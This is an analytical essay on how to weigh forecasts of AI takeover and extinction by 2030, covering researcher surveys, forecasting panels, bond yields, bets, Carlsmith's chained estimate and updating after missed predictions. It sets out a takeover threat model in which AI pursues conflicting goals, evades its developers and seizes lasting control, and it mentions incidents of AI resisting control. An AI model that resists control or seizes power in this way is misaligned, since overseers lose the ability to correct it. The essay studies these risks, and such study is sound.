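Few readers can check Christiano's reasoning or repeat METR's measurements, so they have to decide how far someone else's number should move their own. They can ask how much more likely the speaker would be to give that number if the danger were real than if it were not. Someone who has said "50%" every year for a decade, whatever happened, gives readers no new evidence by repeating it. Suppose a well-informed researcher would be three times as likely to raise the alarm if a takeover were coming than if it were not. A reader who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should then move to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. A second researcher with separate evidence of the same strength would bring the reader to 50%. If both researchers had seen only the same test results, the reader should stay close to 25%.

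### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. The survey reached about 18,500 researchers, and 2,778 (15%) replied. The invitation described the topic vaguely and offered $50, to avoid attracting only people with strong views.

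Researchers received randomly assigned questions. One group of 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group of 774 estimated when the same would be true of every *occupation*, which the survey called "full automation of labor". Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

| Machines outperform people at | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 50% chance by, in the 2023 survey | 10% chance by, in the 2023 survey |
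|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2060 | 2047 | 2027 |
| Every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 2037 |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should also outperform them at every occupation. The two dates should therefore be about the same, but they are 69 years apart. Respondents were split into groups at random, so the gap must come mainly from the questions. Grace and colleagues don't know the exact cause. Those who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption.

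Most AI researchers probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question brought to their attention, so neither 2047 nor 2116 is what they believe. Quoting only one of the dates can make the profession look alarmed or relaxed. Changes between surveys that use the same wording are more informative, and both dates moved earlier. But a forecast that moves by 48 years in about 14 months never deserved much trust. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to both questions into one forecast, which is harder to quote selectively but hides the disagreement.

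Smaller changes to the question also affected the forecasts. Researchers put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away when they named the year themselves, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

The survey asked about extinction in three ways, again with a different random group for each:

| Possible cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Answers | Median | Mean |
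|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so researchers should have given it a lower probability than AI advances in general, but their median for it was twice as high. People often find an outcome more believable once someone describes how it might happen, which is a reason to be careful with vivid scenarios such as *AI 2027*. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers.

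None of these questions had a deadline near 2030, so news reports that "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" can't support or refute a claim about this decade. The 5% also includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of unlikely events as examples. People who work with numbers may be less easily swayed, but a probability given without much thought carries little information.

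The survey's dates were also too late in at least one field, mathematics. Respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that top journals would publish and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems, but AI was solving famous open problems within about three years.

### Newer panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

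The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, and less by 2030. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

The panel's short-range forecasts suggest that these dates may be too late. Members also predicted METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026, which is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. More than four-fifths of the progress that experts expected in eight months had happened within three weeks. The panel also answered six months before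 METR's assessment of Anthropic, which changed many forecasters' minds.

Even a careful organisation can misdescribe such results. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's 2025 announcement of the panel, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events. An expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose it, and that they would be wrong, would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

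Forecasting sites give earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, where anyone can submit forecasts, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasting questions need criteria that a judge can apply, and these tend to describe something easier than AI that can do everything, which explains part of the gap between 2033 and the panel's 2050. Metaculus users have been well calibrated on questions that have closed, but most of those were short-range and none was about AGI.

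RAND's review is most useful for its ratings of different kinds of evidence. Sarma and colleagues consider three signals robust: growth in computing power, corporate investment, and the general shift towards earlier predicted dates. They rate specific dates and economic forecasts low. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, so a robust signal can still be wrong.

The review calls surveys, forecasting sites and computing-power models independent, although it warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and can therefore make the same mistakes. It repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding that experts predict AI no differently from other people. It also describes "full automation of labor" as requiring economic deployment, which is the opposite of how the survey defined it. Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers who checked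 it missed this misreading, which some of the survey's respondents may have shared.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody knows how well this carries over to unusual ones. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered Grace's first extinction question. Those models learned from what people have written about AI risk, so their answers mostly repeat human opinion and shouldn't count as a separate source.

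### Why Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree

A debate between two informed people can show why their probabilities differ, which a survey rarely does. On Patel's podcast in November 2026, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%.

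Erdil traced most of the gap to disagreement over a *software-only singularity*, an intelligence explosion that needs no extra chips and little new real-world data and might fit ten years of progress into six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to call one likely in the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate greatly. Once it does, he expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something, to disappear relatively quickly.

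Nobody has yet measured how strong the feedback is once people are no longer involved, so both can accept METR's assessment of Anthropic and keep their positions. They also disagree about how AIs would treat people they greatly outnumber and outthink, and about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice.

The gap between Kokotajlo's 50% and Erdil's 20% is smaller than it may look. Their odds, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4, differ by a factor of four, so one piece of evidence four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if Erdil is right would move Erdil from 20% to 50%. Both men said the difference was not huge and that society needs a plan that makes sense in either case. Patel adds that such a plan might need a global treaty, which would be harder to reach if the United States keeps antagonising China.

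Erdil and Kokotajlo agree on planning because the explosion could do great harm if people were unprepared. Suppose, for illustration, that preparations cost $100 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of harm if the explosion came. They would be worth paying for at any probability above 10%, so both men should support them. A pause that cost $300 billion and prevented the same harm would be worth it only above 30%, so they should disagree about it. Erdil does think it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo expects people to lose control within a few years unless AI companies slow down substantially.

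Their forecasts for 2027 are easier to check against events. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040.

### What insiders know, and what they could gain

Employees of AI companies see models, test results and research months before anyone else. Their statements about the speed of progress have held up fairly well. METR broadly confirmed what Anthropic had been saying about its pace, and Todd found company leaders only a little too optimistic.

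Inside knowledge is less helpful for predicting the later steps towards takeover. A researcher who has used an unreleased model knows how well it writes code, but has no special knowledge of how armies, courts or voters would react to it. Insiders also disagree widely. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) collected some of their estimates for extinction. Besides Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, Geoffrey Irving gave about 50% with no deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the companies' unpublished evidence settled the question, the estimates of people who had seen it would be closer together.

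They are also self-selected. Someone who thinks AI will never amount to much is unlikely to join a company trying to build superintelligence, and someone who thinks it poses no danger is unlikely to work on making it safe. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) showed how much the choice of group can matter. In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups how likely it was that machines able to do most human jobs would lead to existential catastrophe.

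| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 6% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger gap. Before an event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a version of Grace's question was around 50%, against 5% for the AI researchers. Two years of AI progress and a slight change in wording explain some of the difference, but people who attend a talk on extinction are more likely to be worried about it already.

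A self-selected group can still be right. Doctors who study a disease may worry about it more than other doctors do because they know more about it. It would help to know what insiders believed before they joined their companies. If their estimates rose after they saw unpublished work, that would be evidence about the work. If they already held the same estimates when they joined, their agreement mainly reflects whom the companies hire.

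Friends and colleagues also persuade one another. Häggström wrote that Christiano's words "carry considerable weight" and that the interview with Patel had pushed him further towards short timelines. His response was reasonable, but a reader who counts both men's views is partly counting Christiano's twice. In statistics, if *n* people's errors have an average correlation of *c*, their combined opinion is worth that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent people. With a correlation of 0.6, ten people are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth about 1.7.

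The marketing explanation is that insiders talk about extinction because it makes their product sound powerful. That could attract investors, and frightened governments might pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow. When the warnings spread in September 2026, Zeteo pointed out that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public.

This fits some statements by executives better than it fits what Coxon and his colleagues wrote. Coxon resigned before he posted, and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic, his former employers, of "gambling with our lives". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, backed him. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, said publicly that it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is unlikely to reassure future shareholders. Several of the best-known pessimists, including Yudkowsky, were making these arguments before either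 company existed.

Resigning is better evidence of sincerity than speaking, because it usually costs money. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo doubted that he and his colleagues would give up their shares once the share sale made them rich, and so far nobody has had to choose. People who leave can have other motives, such as a grievance or a desire for attention. But incentives can also make insiders sound less worried than they are. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible.

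The evidence for sincerity is strong enough that readers can set the marketing explanation aside for most of these people. But sincere people can still get the probabilities wrong, especially when their close colleagues all make the same mistake.

### Long-term interest rates

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their behaviour may be a better guide to their beliefs than survey answers. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test based on this in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, is the theory that prices reflect what investors know. The paper argues that long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be high if investors expected either extinction or explosive growth.

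To lend money for ten years is to give up spending it now. Someone who expects to be dead by then gains nothing from the repayment, and someone who expects to be ten times richer will hardly notice it. Both would rather spend today, so they save less and borrow more until interest rates rise. In the standard model,

real interest rate ≈ ρ + θ*g* + *h*

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their spending, θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. If θ is 1, expecting growth of 15% a year instead of 2% would raise the rate by 13 percentage points.

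The table applies this to extinction, on the assumptions that government bonds would otherwise yield 2% above inflation and that all the danger comes before the end of 2030.

| Chance of extinction by the end of 2030, according to investors | Yield on a five-year bond | Yield on a ten-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| 25% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 17.2% | 9.3% |

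In January 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish were writing, the US government's ten-year inflation-protected bonds yielded about 1.5%. For most of 2025 they yielded around 2%. The US Treasury publishes the figure every working day, so anyone can repeat the test. A yield near 2% means that investors as a group put the probability far below Jurkovic's 50%. But we can't use the yield to tell a 1% risk from none, and even a 10% risk adds only about one point to it. Between the end of 2021 and October 2023 it rose by more than three points, mainly because central banks were fighting inflation.

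The interest-rate test can also fail because of how people respond to AI. Workers who expect to lose their wages may save more, which pushes rates down, so low rates are poor evidence against full labour replacement. Heavy borrowing to build data centres pushes rates up even if nobody expects anything dramatic.

Investors may also be wrong. US share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading in several countries, and fell by a third in the next five weeks. Markets correct such mistakes sooner when the people who notice them can profit. An investor who expects extinction can borrow and spend, but banks limit how much, and a few thousand people doing this can't move the world's bond market. They could make a large profit only if other investors became worried while there was still time to spend the money.

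Unlike low bond yields, companies' spending on AI looks like market evidence that AI will soon transform the economy. Sarma and colleagues estimate that big technology firms invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, and they treat this investment as an implicit forecast. They also note that the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions, and that a company may invest only because it fears falling behind a rival. The spending and the low bond yields are compatible if investors expect AI to be very profitable without transforming the whole economy within a few years.

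### Betting on extinction

Bets and prediction markets are poor measures of how likely people think extinction is, because they would pay the pessimist when money is useless. A share that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worth almost nothing even to someone who feels sure that it will, so its price will stay near zero whatever traders believe.

The solution is to pay the pessimist in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, which he can spend before the disaster he expects. If there are still people on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

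Many pairs of people could agree to similar terms today. Suppose a sceptic pays a pessimist $100 now, the pessimist repays a larger sum at the end of 2030, and both value money at 2% a year above inflation. A pessimist who gives extinction a 50% chance should agree to repay up to about $216. A sceptic who gives it a 1% chance should accept anything above about $109. Any sum in between would suit both, and the sum they settle on shows roughly how strongly each of them believes what they say.

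But a bet paid in advance is also a loan. Caplan's terms amount to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate should do that instead, since nobody will collect that debt after an extinction either. Refusing such a bet is therefore weak evidence that a pessimist is insincere. The sceptic also has to trust someone who expects never to repay. The pessimist could set the money aside as security to protect the sceptic, but then couldn't spend it, which was the reason for paying in advance.

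Bets on takeover have a further problem, because people might disagree about whether AI was in control, or the AI might choose the judges. Bets on full labour replacement are easier, since employment statistics can settle them and the winner will still be able to spend the money. Two people who disagree about extinction can also bet on an earlier step, such as whether AI will do nearly all AI research by the end of 2027, and settle the bet while both are alive and able to pay.

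## Combining the evidence into a probability and revising it

A reader can estimate the chance of AI takeover by the end of 2030 by giving each step in the chain a probability and multiplying them. Each probability must be *conditional*, meaning the chance that the step happens if all the earlier ones have. The table does this for three imaginary readers, using illustrative numbers that anyone can replace. These numbers account for the possibility that companies or governments slow AI down, so they are not directly comparable with Jurkovic's 50%.

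| Step, if all the earlier ones have happened | Sceptical | Middle | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work by the end of 2029 | 20% | 50% | 85% |
| Some of this AI pursues goals that conflict with what people want | 30% | 50% | 85% |
| Its developers don't notice, or keep running it anyway | 40% | 60% | 85% |
| By the end of 2030 it has the means to defeat anyone who tries to stop it | 10% | 40% | 80% |
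| It keeps control permanently | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| **AI takeover by the end of 2030** | **0.1%** | **5%** | **47%** |

The alarmed reader's probability is about 390 times the sceptic's, although they differ by no more than a factor of eight on any single step. They differ most on whether AI could defeat people who tried to stop it, and next most on the arrival of expert-level AI, by a factor of about four.

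Suppose new test results persuaded the sceptic that expert-level AI is 85% likely by the end of 2029. The sceptic's estimate of the chance of takeover would rise only from 0.1% to 0.5%. Adopting the alarmed reader's 80% for the fourth step instead would raise it to 1%, and making both changes would raise it to 4%. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence about the first step, so someone could reasonably change their view of AI progress a great deal because of it and still be fairly unworried about takeover. There is much less evidence about the fourth step, because AI agents have broken into companies but have never had to hold out against a government.

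An estimate for extinction needs one more factor, the chance that everyone also dies before the deadline. If the middle reader puts that chance at 15% and the alarmed reader puts it at 30%, their estimates for extinction by the end of 2030 are 0.7% and 14%.

### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known published estimate of this kind is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy. His deadline was 2070, and he gave these probabilities:

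| Premise | Probability, if the earlier ones are true |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or hacking | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that will, but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
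| Some of the AI in use seeks power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith called the numbers "highly-unstable". His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and using low or high values for every premise gave a range of 1% to 40%. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praised the report but called 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

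AI has improved a lot since 2021, which mainly affects Carlsmith's first two premises. Setting both to 100% raises his result from 5% to only 10%. To reach 50%, someone would also have to be much more pessimistic than he was about controlling AI or about how people would respond to its failures. He expected "warning shots", smaller failures that would prompt governments and companies to act, which was one of his main reasons for giving the fourth premise only 65%. The incidents of 2026 were warning shots in this sense, and caused far less than $1 trillion of damage.

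### Why a detailed story seems too likely

At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman ran an experiment on 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, since it requires both the suspension and an invasion. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% with the invasion and 0.14% without it.

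This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*. University students also made it when they gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but 3.1% to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an outcome is once its cause has occurred than how likely both are to occur, and that the higher answer to the easier question raises their estimate without their intending it.

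*AI 2027* can lead readers to make the same mistake, because each event in it makes the next seem natural. A reader might put the chance of an AI takeover of any kind at 10%, then finish the story the next day and give 20% to an AI seizing power and killing people with a biological weapon. If the reader learned something from the story that justifies the 20%, the estimate for any takeover should rise above 20%. Otherwise, the estimate for the specific scenario should fall below 10%. Readers can catch this error by estimating the broad event first, then checking that they give every more specific version a lower probability.

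Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. Someone who can't think of any way for AI to take control should read a scenario in which it does before settling on a probability near zero.

### Why a long list of steps can make the answer too low

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can produce an estimate that is too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

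Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses this case to describe three reasons such estimates come out too low. People fail to imagine how much the success of the early stages would change their minds. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also tend to choose moderate probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Ten stages at 80% each give 11%, and twenty give 1%.

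The first of these could easily affect the middle reader's 5%. Suppose this reader thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. The table shows probabilities for the four steps after expert-level AI arrives.

| Step | If control is hard | If control is easy | Simple average | Correct figure, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goals | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
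| Developers don't notice or don't stop | 90% | 30% | 60% | 78% |
| Means to defeat people | 70% | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| Lasting control | 95% | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| All four | 48% | 0.4% | 9.6% | 24% |

The simple averages are the numbers in the middle reader's column. But if AI turns out to have conflicting goals, control is probably hard, so each later step is more likely than its average suggests. With a 50% chance that expert-level AI arrives in time, the simple averages give the original 5%, while the correct figures give 12%. The middle reader should therefore check whether the 40% for the fourth step was an estimate for a world in which people had already failed twice to control AI.

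One step can also make a later step less likely. For example, an AI that behaves badly in public may frighten governments into acting, which would lower the chance that the next AI succeeds.

Takeover could also happen without every step in the chain. AI that is worse than experts at many things might still seize control, or people might hand over so much authority that they can't take it back. Carlsmith therefore called his 5% a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two for routes that didn't fit his premises.

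Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should use the method, because some events need several things to happen, and a single overall guess can hide them. A commenter on his post recalled that the best forecasters in one large tournament used the method "all the time". A sensible check is to repeat the estimate with fewer steps. Carlsmith reduced his six premises to three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of six. The superforecasters who reviewed his report in 2023 were less consistent. Their median answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%.

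### Checking a forecast against its own dates

A forecast for 2030 also implies a probability for 2027. Jurkovic gave a 50% chance of destruction or disempowerment by the end of 2030, 49 months after his letter. If the risk is the same every month, the chance of either happening by the end of 2027, 13 months after the letter, is 1 − 0.5^(13/49), or about 17%.

That is within the 5 to 20% chance he gave that people would be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. But his range also covers severe disruption without a takeover, which he warned could be "much more disruptive than COVID", according to Faisal. If disruption alone accounts for half of that range, his chance of takeover by then is 2.5 to 10%, so most of the risk he sees must come later.

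This is consistent if he expects the danger to grow as AI improves. If the chance of takeover by the end of 2027 is 5%, the risk would have to average about 19% a year over the next three years for the total to reach 50% by the end of 2030. A forecaster who gave 50% by 2030 but no more than 5% for any single year would be contradicting themselves, because four years at 5% add up to a total risk of less than 19%.

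### What to conclude when a date passes

If takeover hasn't happened by the end of 2027, a forecaster who spread Jurkovic's 50% evenly should lower the chance for the end of 2030 to 40%, only because less time remains. Someone who still says 50% in January 2028 has raised their estimate of the monthly risk by more than a third and should be able to cite evidence for the increase.

A missed date can also show that a forecaster's model of AI progress is too fast. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to two models. The fast one gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date, and the slow one gives it 5%. If the date passes without the milestone, the fast model's new weight is

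(0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 34%

If the milestone arrives on time, the fast model's weight rises to 91%. A hit changes the reader's mind far more than a miss because a hit was very unlikely under the slow model, while hits and misses were equally likely under the fast model.

| Result | Weight on the fast model |
|---|---|
| Before the first date | 50% |
| One miss | 34% |
| Two misses | 22% |
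| Three misses | 13% |

The later rows assume that the models make forecasts of 50% and 5% again each time.

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 can be checked in July 2027. Read as a 50% forecast, it compares with 6% from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. After a miss, a reader who had trusted both models equally would assign about 35% probability to Anthropic's. This calculation treats the result as a yes or no, but how close AI came also matters. A miss would count much less against Anthropic's model if AI were doing 95% of AI research than if progress had stalled.

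### When postponement becomes an evasion

Moving a forecast's date can be the right response to a missed prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*. They calculated that if that pace continued, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027, and they gave reasons it might take longer still. When later evidence pointed to faster progress, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, reminding readers that it had said it would update in both directions.

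Postponing a prediction is evasive when the forecaster is as confident in the new date as in the old one and can't name anything they now believe less. If someone says every two years that there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within the next two years, each of those forecasts might be correct if the risk is steady. But if they were all correct, there would be only a 6% chance of four misses in a row. By then an honest forecaster should have lowered the probability as well as moved the date.

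Forecasters can also avoid admitting a miss by reinterpreting what they predicted. If AI plainly can't run AI research in July 2027, Anthropic could still say that a "country of geniuses" exists in some departments, much as Amodei called his prediction about code "absolutely true" when it held on many teams but not all. A forecaster could also point to a delay that nobody had previously counted as a slowdown. A clarification is more convincing if earlier records support it, as they did when Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median.

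Sceptics can also refuse to learn from a missed forecast. An example is someone who said in 2022 that AI couldn't win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2030, and who now says the medal never mattered. Such sceptics should say in advance which ability would change their minds.

### Signs to watch in 2027 and 2028

The table compares the predictions of a fast view and a slow view. Entries without a named forecaster are inferences from the estimates discussed above.

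| Date | Sign | Fast view | Slow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takeover** | | | |
| July 2027 | AI can do virtually all AI research and development | About 50% (Anthropic in 2025) | 6% (Greenblatt in 2025) |
| October 2027 | Anthropic's gain on its capability index over the past year | Well above 29 points | 15 to 29 points |
| End of 2027 | A Superhuman AI Researcher exists | More likely than not (Lifland and colleagues) | Unlikely |
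| End of 2028 | An intelligence explosion has produced AI more competent than any human expert | Above 50% (Kokotajlo) | About 20% (Erdil) |
| End of 2028 | Incidents in which AI resists control | More serious with each generation of models | Rarer, and developers catch them sooner |
| **Work** | | | |
| End of 2027 | Share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job | 27%, if on a steady path to 99% unemployment in 2030 | About 80% |
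| End of 2027 | US unemployment | Below 5%, even if job losses from AI double every six months | 4.1% to 4.5% |
| End of 2028 | US unemployment | About 6%, if job losses from AI double every six months | 4% to 5% |
| End of 2028 | General-purpose robots made that year | Millions | Well under one million |

The most useful signs are those on which the two views differ most, so unemployment at the end of 2027 will be weak evidence about accelerating job losses. The share of people with jobs at that date will be decisive evidence about Yampolskiy's prediction, unless he expects nearly all the losses in the final three years.

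Most of the takeover signs are about the speed of AI progress, so even if the fast view proves completely right, that should have a limited effect on the chance of takeover. Suppose the middle reader gives a 27% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. If one arrives, the reader might raise the first step of the chain from 50% to 90%, which would raise the chance of takeover from about 5% to 9%. If none arrives, the first step might fall to 35% and the chance of takeover to about 3%. Incidents in which AI resists control would affect the middle steps of the chain, though a rise in reported incidents could also mean that companies are looking harder for them.

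### What 1%, 10% and 50% justify

People can't decide what to do from a probability alone. They also have to consider what an action would require them to give up, how much it would help, and whether they could reverse it. A private citizen can do little to change the chance of takeover and mostly has to decide how to live with it, but a government can change the risk itself. Amodei also says the risk can be changed, rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

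| Chance of takeover by the end of 2030 | A person could reasonably | A government could reasonably |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Keep two weeks' food and water and some cash at home | Require independent tests, incident reports and better security, and prepare ways to slow AI development |
| 10% | Also build up savings, learn skills that are useful in several jobs, and press politicians to act | Also require waiting periods, take the power to stop dangerous training, and start negotiating a treaty |
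| 50% | Also bring forward what they would most regret missing, while keeping commitments they will need if the forecast is wrong | Pause the most dangerous research while it seeks an international agreement |

Jurkovic himself recommends the food and cash, which would be just as useful after a flood or a power cut. Cheap preparations with several uses are worth making even if his 50% estimate is wrong.

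For governments, preparing to slow down is a similar precaution. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. The statement doesn't call for an immediate slowdown, so someone who puts the risk at 1% can support it. One signatory warned that a badly implemented version could make things worse.

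A pause has a larger downside, because it also delays the benefits of AI. Suppose a one-year pause would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and without the pause, AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths worldwide each year. Then 6 million people would die because of the delay. The table compares these deaths with the average number of lives the pause would save, out of a world population of eight billion.

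| Risk of extinction without a pause | Lives saved on average | Lives lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | 6 million |
| 10% | 80 million | 6 million |
| 50% | 400 million | 6 million |

At 1%, the decision is close, and slightly different assumptions would reverse it. At 10% or more, the benefit is so much larger than the cost that the main question is whether the pause would reduce the risk at all. The benefit would be smaller if most people survived the takeover, and larger for anyone who also counts future generations.

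Amodei and Lifland disagree on roughly this point. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead would last. Both men take the risk seriously, so evidence about how China would respond would help settle their dispute more than a more accurate probability would.

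Mowshowitz adds that a good plan has to work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or much later. A government that relied on an emergency pause would need to know what research it wanted to finish during the pause and how the pause would end.

### Choices that are hard to reverse

Jurkovic warned his family that AI could derail plans for education, careers and children within one to five years. Some people have already changed their lives because of forecasts like this. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) collects several cases from newspapers, including a software engineer who quit a corporate job to join a police department. The median pay for American software developers was $135,980 in May 2025, and the government expects their number to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035.

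A calculation shows how sure someone in that position should be of losing their job before leaving for financial reasons. Suppose a programmer earns $136,000 a year and could earn $80,000 in a safer job. Staying for four years earns them an extra $224,000 if the job lasts. If it disappears after two years, they earn only an extra $112,000 and then have to change career at the same time as many others, which might cost $250,000 in lost income and training. That leaves them $138,000 worse off than if they had left at once. On these numbers, leaving now pays only if the chance of losing the job is above 62%. If changing career late would cost $100,000, staying would be better even if the job were certain to disappear after two years.

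The calculation leaves out happiness, which mattered to Chris. He said AI had taken much of the fun out of coding. People may also know things about their own work that no national forecast covers. Jim O'Quinn, a Canadian graphic designer who became a personal trainer in 2023, said he had seen AI devalue the skills he brought to the job. His experience is better evidence for his decision than a podcast guest's prediction about the whole economy.

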